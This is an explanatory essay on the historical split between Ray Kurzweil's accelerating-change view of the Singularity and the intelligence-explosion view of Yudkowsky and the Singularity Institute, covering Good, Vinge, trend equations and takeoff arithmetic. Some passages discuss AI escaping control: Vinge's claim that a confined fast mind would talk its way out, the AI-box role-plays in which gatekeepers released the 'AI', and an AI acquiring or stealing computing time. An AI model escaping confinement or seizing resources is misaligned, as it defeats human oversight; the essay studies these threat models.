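# The split between the accelerating-change and intelligence-explosion schools of the Singularity

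## The people, the organisations and the word "Singularity" before 2006

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, above all machine intelligence, advances beyond people's ability to follow or direct it. In the 2000s, two groups used the word for different expectations. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil and like-minded people expected technology to keep accelerating along smooth curves until people merged with their machines. The self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence expected a machine to start improving itself, at a pace that might leave humans unable to control the outcome.

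The Institute began in 2000 as a project to bring about smarter-than-human AI and make it go well. From 2006 it ran the best-known conference on the subject, the Singularity Summit, where the two groups shared a stage for some years. In December 2012 it sold the conference, and a month later it dropped "Singularity" from its name, though it still expected smarter-than-human machines. Its reasons for giving up both the event and the word are hard to understand without knowing how much the word had come to cover. Even a well-informed outsider could confuse the groups. The science journalist John Horgan recalled, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

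### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He gave the argument its usual three-step form six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

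1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. The better machines would be better designers in their turn. The cycle would repeat, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) quotes this passage but stops just before the proviso.

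Good still wanted to move quickly. He opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the century ended. He had already recognised the danger in 1959, when he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

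The three steps leave the speed of the process open, and they assume that each generation of machines finds enough left to improve. The process depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the abilities it uses to make its next improvements. Later writers called the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI a soft takeoff if it takes years and a hard takeoff if it takes hours to months. Good's argument is compatible with either, so a person can accept all of it without expecting to be caught by surprise.

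### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, attached the word "Singularity" to the creation of minds greater than the human one. His own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine, from January 1983, as his first attempt at the subject in print. Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four routes:

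- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Three of the four depend largely on better hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Vinge based his date on that curve, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the forecast might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people thought, the machines of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Designers would then be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of improving hardware, so its performance would level off in the early 2000s and no runaway would follow.

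Vinge quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann's colleague Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with him about ever accelerating technological progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, progress would only bring a glut of technical riches. The later camps divide roughly along this line, with Kurzweil's use of the word closer to von Neumann's and Yudkowsky's closer to Vinge's.

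Vinge's most distinctive claim was that human models of the future would stop working once there were minds that could think faster than ours. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that minds that run such experiments faster still would open a gap like the one between people and animals. He thought science-fiction writers had already met the problem, since their most careful extrapolations now ran into an "opaque wall" a short way into the future. Yudkowsky called this view the event horizon in 2007, when he divided Singularity thinking into three schools.

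Vinge recognised that speed alone does not make a mind unforeseeable. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. His example was a dog's mind, which would probably never arrive at a human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand dog-years. He wrote that most speculation deals with the weak kind, where human analogies still help, but that the strong kind is the better guide to what would follow. His essay does not keep strictly to the claim that nothing can be foreseen, since it discusses possible outcomes such as human extinction and a world in which human-like minds are kept as components for dull work.

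The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such a mind, physically or by rules, and using its results after inspection. Vinge thought that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky later acted out the first objection in what he called AI-box experiments. The wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records three role-plays between 2002 and 2005 in which he played a confined AI and another person played the gatekeeper. Each time, the gatekeeper let the AI out. Three volunteers arguing with a human are only slight evidence about machines, but they are some evidence against the confident reply that a gatekeeper would simply refuse.

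Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification, his term for strengthening human minds through networks and interfaces, would be safer than pure AI. He also judged it easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. By the end of the essay he was no longer sure that it was safer. One of his reviewers had pointed out that it could create a sinister elite, and Vinge added that evolution has left people with a tendency towards deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack. He thought banning such work would only hand the lead to someone else, because each step in automation brought such a large military and economic advantage. People could still choose the initial conditions, as one may choose where to set off an avalanche, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

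### The founding of the Singularity Institute

By 2005, organisations had formed around both ideas. Kurzweil, known for his reading machines for the blind and electronic keyboards, published *The Singularity Is Near* that year and predicted the Singularity for around 2045. John Smart, a futurist, led the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit focused on the acceleration of technology in general. It held the Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford University from 2003 to 2005. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, became the Singularity Institute's most prominent donor.

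Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, at seventeen. By 1999 he controlled a mailing list for singularitarians, by which he meant people who expect a technological Singularity and think that people should act to make it go well. On 1 January 2000 he published "The Singularitarian Principles" and "The Plan to Singularity". Kurzweil used the word "singularitarian" more loosely, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they act on it.

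Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, who paid for its start, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The mission in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI built so that its goals stay good for people as it grows more capable. The founders meant to build this AI themselves. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Institute a different aim, which is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

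Vinge had listed other routes to superhuman intelligence, but Yudkowsky chose AI over human enhancement, at first because of budgets and time. He explained his reasoning in a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted back to him years later. He would have been glad to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but thought it needed at least a hundred million dollars a year and a way past the legal problems with the American drug regulator. Nobody was offering the money, and Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, was continuing. He was also in a hurry because he feared that people would have weapons based on nanotechnology before they had a superintelligence to help them survive.

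### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The founder of an institute for safe AI began by thinking that AI needed no safety work. He reconstructed his reasoning of 1997, and took it apart, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a run of autobiographical essays from 2008. Suppose that life has no meaning, so that all outcomes are equally good. Then no action is better than another, and this case drops out of any calculation about what to do. That leaves the case in which life does have a meaning. People have argued over it for thousands of years without settling it, so the sensible course is to build a mind clever enough to find the answer. Such a mind would then act on what it found. His mistake, as he later saw it, was to assume that an argument able to compel any mind whatever is the same thing as what people mean by "right". (In the later edited text of the essay, "the intelligence explosion"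 has replaced "the Singularity" of the original, so that the word has gone even from the memoir.)

Memoirs written a decade later deserve some suspicion, but a mailing list exchange from December 1998 supports this one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the interests of living people should affect how hard anyone pushed for the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that if this was objectively the moral view, it would also bind the minds that came after the Singularity. If morality did not bind them, there would be a real problem, but he saw no way to find out whether it did except by trying. Bostrom answered that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence.

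Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor. He recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that it occurred to him that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Atkins, who funded the Institute, was presumably one of them. Such people would have reason to oppose his project and back a rival, which contradicted his belief that nobody could have a justified conflict of interest over it. To repair the argument, he began to work out what fallback morality a programmer could write into an AI. Friendly AI thus began as a fix to a plan he still believed in. But working on it forced him to think about morality as something a programmer would have to specify, and this gradually weakened his belief that it would take care of itself.

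In 2001 the Institute published Yudkowsky's book-length "Creating Friendly AI" and began work on Flare, a programming language for AI. He had accepted that an AI could be dangerous, yet he still meant to start coding as soon as the money arrived. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated his break with this approach to late 2002. By then he had come to think of an AI as an optimisation process, a system that steers the world towards whatever target it has. Only a very small share of the possible targets are ones that people could live with. He concluded that an AI built on his 1997 ideas would have missed them and everyone would have died. He had once thought the intelligence explosion invulnerable, but now he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me" (Yudkowsky, 2008). He resolved to stop until he knew positively that it was safe to continue. Good reasons for haste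 did not count, because they would not make a faulty design work.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, found the rule impractical. He objected in the comments under the 2008 essay that a group that solves Friendliness before it has a concrete design will probably overlook important things and is unlikely to be the first to build a powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate part to be finished first, since doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", and that there was no sense in winning a race to build a machine that kills its makers. Legg's point that such a group is unlikely to finish first still stands.

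The evidence for a clean break in 2002 is mixed. Yudkowsky's belief that intelligence brings morality is on record from 1998, and the work on Friendly AI from 2000 and 2001, but the only source for the sudden realisation is his own memory. The Institute's cancellation of Flare in 2003 fits his account. However, its update to supporters that April still asked for bright programmers, and the mission to "create" an AI stayed in its filings through 2006. Ben Garfinkel, who went through the old papers and mailing lists, took a less flattering view in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought that some dramatic and confident belief about where technology was heading had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's own account, because he had changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do by default while still believing that one was coming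 and that almost everything depended on it.

He now lacked an account of the target. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to supply one, and remarked in passing that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence" for what he meant. Meanwhile, the Institute began to look for an audience. It hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004 and sponsored that year's conference of the World Transhumanist Association, a group for people who want to use technology to extend human abilities. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Smart was already holding his conferences. Thiel's support began that December, when he offered to match donations up to $100,000 in a drive called the Singularity Challenge. The Institute had raised the full amount by 19 February 2006.

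## The accelerating-change case for a smooth path to merger

Kurzweil extrapolated from a century of figures on the cost of computing, whereas Good reasoned about what a machine that nobody had built would do. Kurzweil concluded that people would merge with their machines, and he thought a long run of ordinary improvements would get them there. He made the case in a long essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), and again in a book four years later.

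In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) traces his habit of studying trends to his work as an inventor in the 1970s. He had noticed that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when engineers can make them work. An inventor therefore has to design for the technology and the market that will exist when the product is ready.

### Linear intuition and compound growth

Kurzweil thought most long-range forecasts fail because forecasters assume change will continue at the pace they have recently experienced. He called this the "intuitive linear" view, and people fall into it because any exponential curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. An exponential quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each period instead of gaining a constant amount, so the error is small over a few years and enormous over fifty.

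One of his best examples is the human genome. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would take ten thousand years, but if output doubled every year, it would be done during the fourteenth. The project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

This reasoning is easy to misapply, and Kurzweil did so himself. In the 2001 essay he argued that the economic growth of the 1990s was not a bubble and that share prices should triple once investors stopped assuming linear growth. By 2005 he thought the rise in share prices between 1997 and 2000 had far exceeded what exponential growth could justify, although internet use had grown smoothly through the boom and bust. A smooth trend in a technology does not carry over to everything that depends on it, which matters when he moves from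 computing power to intelligence.

### How new paradigms keep the curve going

Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth in any single technology eventually stops, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat when food and space run out. He called a technical approach a paradigm and described its life as an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling-off as the approach nears its limits. But he claimed that engineers then turn to another approach, and that the chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential.

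Kurzweil used the law of accelerating returns to explain why the chain should continue. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so progress speeds up. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate itself. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applied the law to both.

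Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They belonged to five successive paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law covers only integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

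In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he told the same history from his own experience. As a student he had shared an IBM computer that took up half a building. The computer in a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain per dollar. He expected another billionfold gain within 25 years.

He thought the resources for this growth would last because an evolutionary process produces many of the resources it needs. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and changing markets keep creating new problems for them to solve. He conceded that matter and energy ultimately limit growth, but did not expect that limit to constrain it for a century or more.

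He also had to explain how anyone could predict the overall course of technology when individual projects are so unpredictable. In a Q&A on *The Singularity Is Near*, he compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. The comparison suits the thousands of small improvements within a paradigm better than the jump from one paradigm to the next, because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules and computing had changed paradigm only four times.

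Kurzweil extended his curve back to the origin of life. He plotted major events, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, on logarithmic scales, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. The points fell near a straight line, and they still did when he combined fifteen lists of events from different authors and reference works.

This is weaker evidence than the computing data. People know recent history in more detail, so they list its events closer together. The wait from one event to the next also cannot be longer than the time from that first event to the present, which forces all the points to one side of a diagonal. A straight line near that diagonal means that the waits shrink in proportion to the distance from the present, which is different from a fixed doubling time. The events therefore bunch up towards whatever year the author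 counts back from.

### The equations

The 2001 essay expresses the law for computing in equations with three quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers; and t, time. The simple version of the equations makes two assumptions.

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.

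Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V grows at the same rate. Better computers help engineers learn to build better computers, but the doubling time stays constant.

The doubling time in Kurzweil's data had shrunk, so he added a third assumption, that spending on computing also grows exponentially. Call the spending N, with N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by the computing power that each dollar buys:

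dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of W now rises exponentially, in step with spending. The solution is a double exponential, with A a constant:

W = A · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)]

The loop between computers and knowledge therefore produces only ordinary exponential growth. The second exponential comes from the growth in spending, which Kurzweil added to the model as an assumption.

This derivation follows the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but ends with a different formula, V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Kurzweil also called this formula a double exponential, but it isn't one, because raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, which leaves a constant raised to a multiple of t². Its growth rate rises in a straight line, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential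 doubles at regular intervals. The error doesn't affect his forecasts, because he took those from a separate curve fitted to the data, which is a true double exponential.

A bigger problem is that the model does not match the data it is meant to explain. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending. Between the early twentieth century and 2000, the doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate tripled, but spending rose by far more. Kurzweil wrote that the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and earned more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005. Taken literally, his model predicts a much sharper acceleration than he found. The model offers a reason why growth might speed up, but Kurzweil got his numbers by extending a trend.

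In the appendix Kurzweil also considered equations, such as dW/dt = W², in which knowledge becomes infinite at a definite moment, a singularity in the mathematical sense. He set them aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far fitted a double exponential. His Singularity is therefore a period of very steep but finite growth, which would look like a sudden break only to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

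### The 20,000 years of progress

Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He based this on his estimate that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles roughly every decade. Ten doublings would make the rate 1,024 times higher by 2100, but the total progress depends on how one counts it within each decade.

| Rate applied to each decade | Years of progress, 21st century | Years of progress, 20th century |
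|---|---|---|
| Rate at the end of the decade | 20,460 | 20.0 |
| Continuously rising rate | 14,759 | 14.4 |
| Rate at the start of the decade | 10,230 | 10.0 |

The first row is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024). It matches Kurzweil's 20,000 years and also the "about twenty years" he gave in 2005 for the whole twentieth century. But it applies the pace reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Continuous growth fits his description better and gives about 14,800 years.

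So the method of counting alone can change the figure by a factor of two. The doubling time matters even more. With continuous growth, doubling every nine years gives about 28,700 years of progress, while doubling every eleven gives about 8,600. Kurzweil called his ten-year doubling time approximate, so his calculation supports only an estimate on the order of ten thousand years.

His related claim, that this century will see about a thousand times as much progress as the last, depends less on the method of calculation. The ratio is 1,024 on all three methods if the rate doubled every decade in both centuries. But his inputs were inconsistent. In the 2001 essay, and in a talk published as Edge's *The Singularity*, he counted the twentieth century as 25 years of progress instead of 20, which lowers the ratio to 800.

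Kurzweil also wrote that people would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and the same again in seven. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, Michael Bess objected that this soon becomes absurd if it continues. The objection holds if each interval is half the one before, because the intervals then add up to 28 years and progress becomes infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive twenty-year portions of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the later ones shrink so slowly that their sum has no upper limit. Bess read too much into the two intervals, which Kurzweil chose as an illustration.

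### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable. An exponential curve has no such point, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. Kurzweil needed a fixed benchmark to get dates from the curve, and he used the human brain.

In 2001 he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, multiplying a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In 2005 he thought about 10¹⁶ would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, while a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹. On his fitted curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. Errors in the estimate did not worry him much, because he calculated that even if the brain needed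 a thousand times more computation, the date would slip by only about nine years.

Hardware was the easier half, as he acknowledged, because a fast enough computer still needs the right software. For that he relied mainly on copying the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. One of them, Lloyd Watts, had turned findings about the auditory system into software that could locate and identify sounds. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's initial design cannot be hopelessly complex, since the genome that specifies it holds only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant. (He mentioned another route in 2001, which was to train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all of the world's literature, but he found the brain the more compelling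 model.)

Kurzweil expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that people cannot tell it from a human, by 2029. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said AI would lag behind hardware because computers would be powerful enough by 2020, but researchers would not yet have finished working out how the brain works.

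This is the weakest step in the argument. Better scans let researchers see more of the brain but may not help them understand it any faster. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed Kurzweil's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. It is therefore unclear why the software and hardware should arrive together.

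Human-level AI is only the precursor of the Singularity for Kurzweil. AI Impacts reconstructed his route to the later date roughly as follows.

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is ten billion people times 10¹⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
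3. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. The same spending will then add 10³⁵ a year, a billion times the human total.

Kurzweil judged the third stage profound enough to count as the Singularity and dated it to 2045. AI Impacts saw no clear reason for the threshold of a billion, since the events of the early 2030s would already seem disruptive enough. Kurzweil's own appendix also puts the third stage slightly later, with $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049. The 2045 date therefore depends on his judgement of when change becomes overwhelming, as well as on the curve.

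Kurzweil's account includes the feedback loop that Good described, and the Singularity comes when unenhanced people can no longer follow the progress it produces. He needed this loop to answer the objection that progress must level off when it becomes too fast for the people who make it. He argued that machines would take over the work and keep the acceleration going. He opened a section of the 2005 book with a quotation from the writer Michael Anissimov, who expected "a fundamental discontinuity" once the first transhuman intelligence began to improve itself, but Kurzweil expected the same loop to continue the existing trend.

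### How people and machines would merge

The same trends would bring machines into the brain. Kurzweil expected that by about 2030 engineers would have nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with the neurons and with one another. They could replace signals from the senses with virtual ones and add connections to the brain's hundred trillion. As precedents, he cited implants for hearing and for Parkinson's disease, and an experiment in which scientists at the Max Planck Institute controlled a living leech's movements from a computer. Unlike the implants, nanobots would need no surgery and could leave on command.

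Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, put the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI in 2029. On that schedule, people would have the basic tools for merging with machines a few years before machines matched human intelligence.

Merger in this sense soon produces minds that are mostly machine. The biological part of a brain stays about as capable as it is now, while the machine part at least doubles in power every year. If the machine part starts at one per cent of the whole, it overtakes the biological part within seven years. Kurzweil expected the machine part to become dominant during the 2030s.

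He thought all this would come about in small steps, driven mainly by commerce, with no single moment at which people would have to decide on it. At his own speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. The previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the current price, and nobody wanted the one before that even for free. He thought millions of such advances, each with its own economic justification, would lead to machines of human intelligence and beyond.

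Kurzweil counted the result as human, because the machines would derive from human civilisation and partly from the design of the brain. That is a choice about how to use the word, and does not settle how such minds would behave. He expected them to respect their biological heritage and to use only a trivial part of their powers to meet the needs of people who stayed unenhanced. But he did not think anyone could force them to, and wrote in 2006 that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". His optimism therefore depends heavily on people being part of the superintelligence, though merger might not protect them.

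Kurzweil was less certain what would become of the individual. If someone copied his brain into a computer while he slept, the new Ray would have all his memories, but the old Ray would still exist and would object to being destroyed. If he instead replaced his neurons with artificial ones a few at a time, he would never seem to disappear, yet the outcome would be the same as copying him and destroying the original. He left the puzzle open, adding that the body already replaces its own particles all the time.

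### Moravec's heirs and Smart's compression

The roboticist Hans Moravec shows that one can accept a smooth curve in computing power without expecting a merger. His 1988 book *Mind Children* followed the progress of robots and reached much the same conclusion as Kurzweil about machine intelligence. In *Robot* (1999), as Kurzweil reports, Moravec described the robots of the 2040s as "evolutionary heirs" that would learn human skills and share human goals and values. He thought improvements to biology would only ever make people "second-class robots", so in his version robots take over from humans and carry on their values.

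John Smart, who ran the Accelerating Change conferences, disagreed with Kurzweil about what causes the acceleration. He attributed it to what he called MEST compression, in which each new stage of development gets more done with less matter, energy, space and time. Smart considered the Singularity the inevitable result. Kurzweil also thought the trend very robust, but he thought market competition did more to drive it, so a change in what people are willing to pay for would affect his version more.

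### Kurzweil's position in 2024

Kurzweil repeated his two main dates in a 2017 statement quoted in *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*: 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity. But his description of the Singularity had changed. The factor of a billion, which he used in 2005 to compare the machines built in one year with all human brains, was now how much people would multiply their own intelligence by merging with AI.

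His book *The Singularity Is Nearer* followed in 2024. According to the publisher's summary, Kurzweil predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and that people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI by 2045. The expected gain is now a millionfold, a thousandth of the 2017 figure, though the date is the same.

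In an interview from the same year, *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I*, Kurzweil held up a chart of the computing power that a dollar had bought over 85 years and said it showed why the Singularity was only twenty years away. He also said that nobody can anticipate what something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain will do. On this point he sounded closer to Vinge than he had in 2005, when he found it difficult, "although not impossible", to see past the event horizon.

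## The intelligence-explosion case for a feedback loop beyond human control

Kurzweil placed machine intelligence at the far end of a curve that began with mechanical calculators, but the Singularity Institute thought it did not belong on that curve. Yudkowsky (2006) made the case in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, and the final version appeared as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He wrote that AI should not share a graph with medicine, manufacturing and energy, because AI might take over its own development, whereas a skyscraper will not start doing its own engineering however tall it grows.

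He thought people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them compare Einstein with other humans, when they should compare humans with other animals. On that scale, the range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot. Guns are a product of intelligence, which undercuts the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun. Early humans had weak teeth and claws, and nothing about them suggested that their descendants would drive tanks. An AI that starts with little physical power could likewise gain a great deal through what it invents.

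Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the Institute's research staff, took the case to the Singularity Summit of 2009. Salamon, in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, made four claims:

1. Intelligence can radically transform the world.
2. An intelligence explosion may be sudden.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill people and destroy practically everything they care about.
4. A controlled one could save them, which is difficult to achieve but worth the effort.

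In a rough transcript of the talk, she says "would kill us" when she lists the claims and "could kill us" when she returns to the third. Her argument supports a claim between the two in strength, and she concluded that almost any powerful AI is likely to destroy people unless its designers have specifically prevented it.

### Machines that design machines

Salamon told her audience she would leave out Moore's Law and other models of accelerating change. She did not know when AI would arrive, who would build it or how it would work, so she looked for features that most routes to AI would share. One is that a more intelligent helper is useful for almost any long-term goal. Past a certain level of ability, an AI's best move would therefore be to build a more intelligent AI with the same goal, and the new AI would have the same reason to build another.

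She gave several reasons why this might happen suddenly. The first digital mind is hard to make, but once it exists it can be copied. If it needed a million dollars' worth of computing a day, hardware would hold the process back, but if it ran on an ordinary computer, it could soon run on billions of them. Educating a person takes twenty years and often has unexpected results, whereas a programmer could test a change to a digital mind in minutes, keep it if it worked and copy it to every machine. The argument depends on machines being able to design better machines, and on there being enough improvements left for them to find, but not on computers improving at any particular rate.

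Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalled raising a related point with Kurzweil in 2001, the first time they were in the same room. Kurzweil had a chart on which a $1,000 computer became as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend should stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that these minds were exactly what would keep it going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes the wrong way round. Chips improve as fast as engineers can solve the problems of making them, so much faster engineers should beat the old trend. (He allowed that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his view since.)

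Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, then start running on the computers themselves. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that nine, and the third 4.5, so the total approaches 36 months, at which point the speed becomes infinite. This assumes the researchers move to faster machines only after each doubling. If their speed rises continuously, the limit is about 26 months. Yudkowsky did not take the 36 months literally, since physical limits would intervene, but he thought the calculation pointed in the right direction. Kurzweil had considered equations that also reach infinity in a finite time and had set them aside.

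By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. An investor who can keep reinvesting should look at the return per unit of time. A hundredfold gain that takes a year is worth far less than a gain of 0.1 per cent an hour, which compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI would therefore improve its own algorithms first, then buy or steal time on existing computers, and wait for a new chip factory only if everything else had failed. Because the Institute's argument does not rely on a trend, it gives no date for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought that people probably cannot know the timing in advance.

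### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compared recursive self-improvement to nuclear fission, a comparison that *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes as frequent. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". At the time, physicists needed hours or weeks of work to split a handful of nuclei. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite in which each fission set off others.

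The behaviour of such a process depends on a number called k. In a pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. For AI, let it be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. One improvement then leads to k more in the next cycle, k² in the one after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is finite:

1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)

With k = 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, with k = 0.9 to ten, and with k = 0.99 to a hundred. An AI just below the threshold could therefore improve itself a lot before its progress stopped.

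If k is above 1, the number of improvements per cycle keeps growing, and in the long run the AI's accumulated capability doubles as often as that number does. With k = 1.001, a doubling takes about 693 cycles (ln 2 / ln 1.001), so the time it takes depends only on how long each cycle lasts.

| Length of one cycle | Doubling time, k = 1.001 | Doubling time, k = 1.01 | Doubling time, k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
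| One month | 58 years | 5.8 years | 7.3 months |
| One day | 1.9 years | 70 days | 7.3 days |
| One hour | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7.3 hours |

An AI with k = 1.001 and monthly cycles has crossed the threshold, but people would have decades to respond. With the same k and hourly cycles, its capability would more than double every month. A fast explosion therefore requires k above 1 and either short cycles or a very large gain per cycle.

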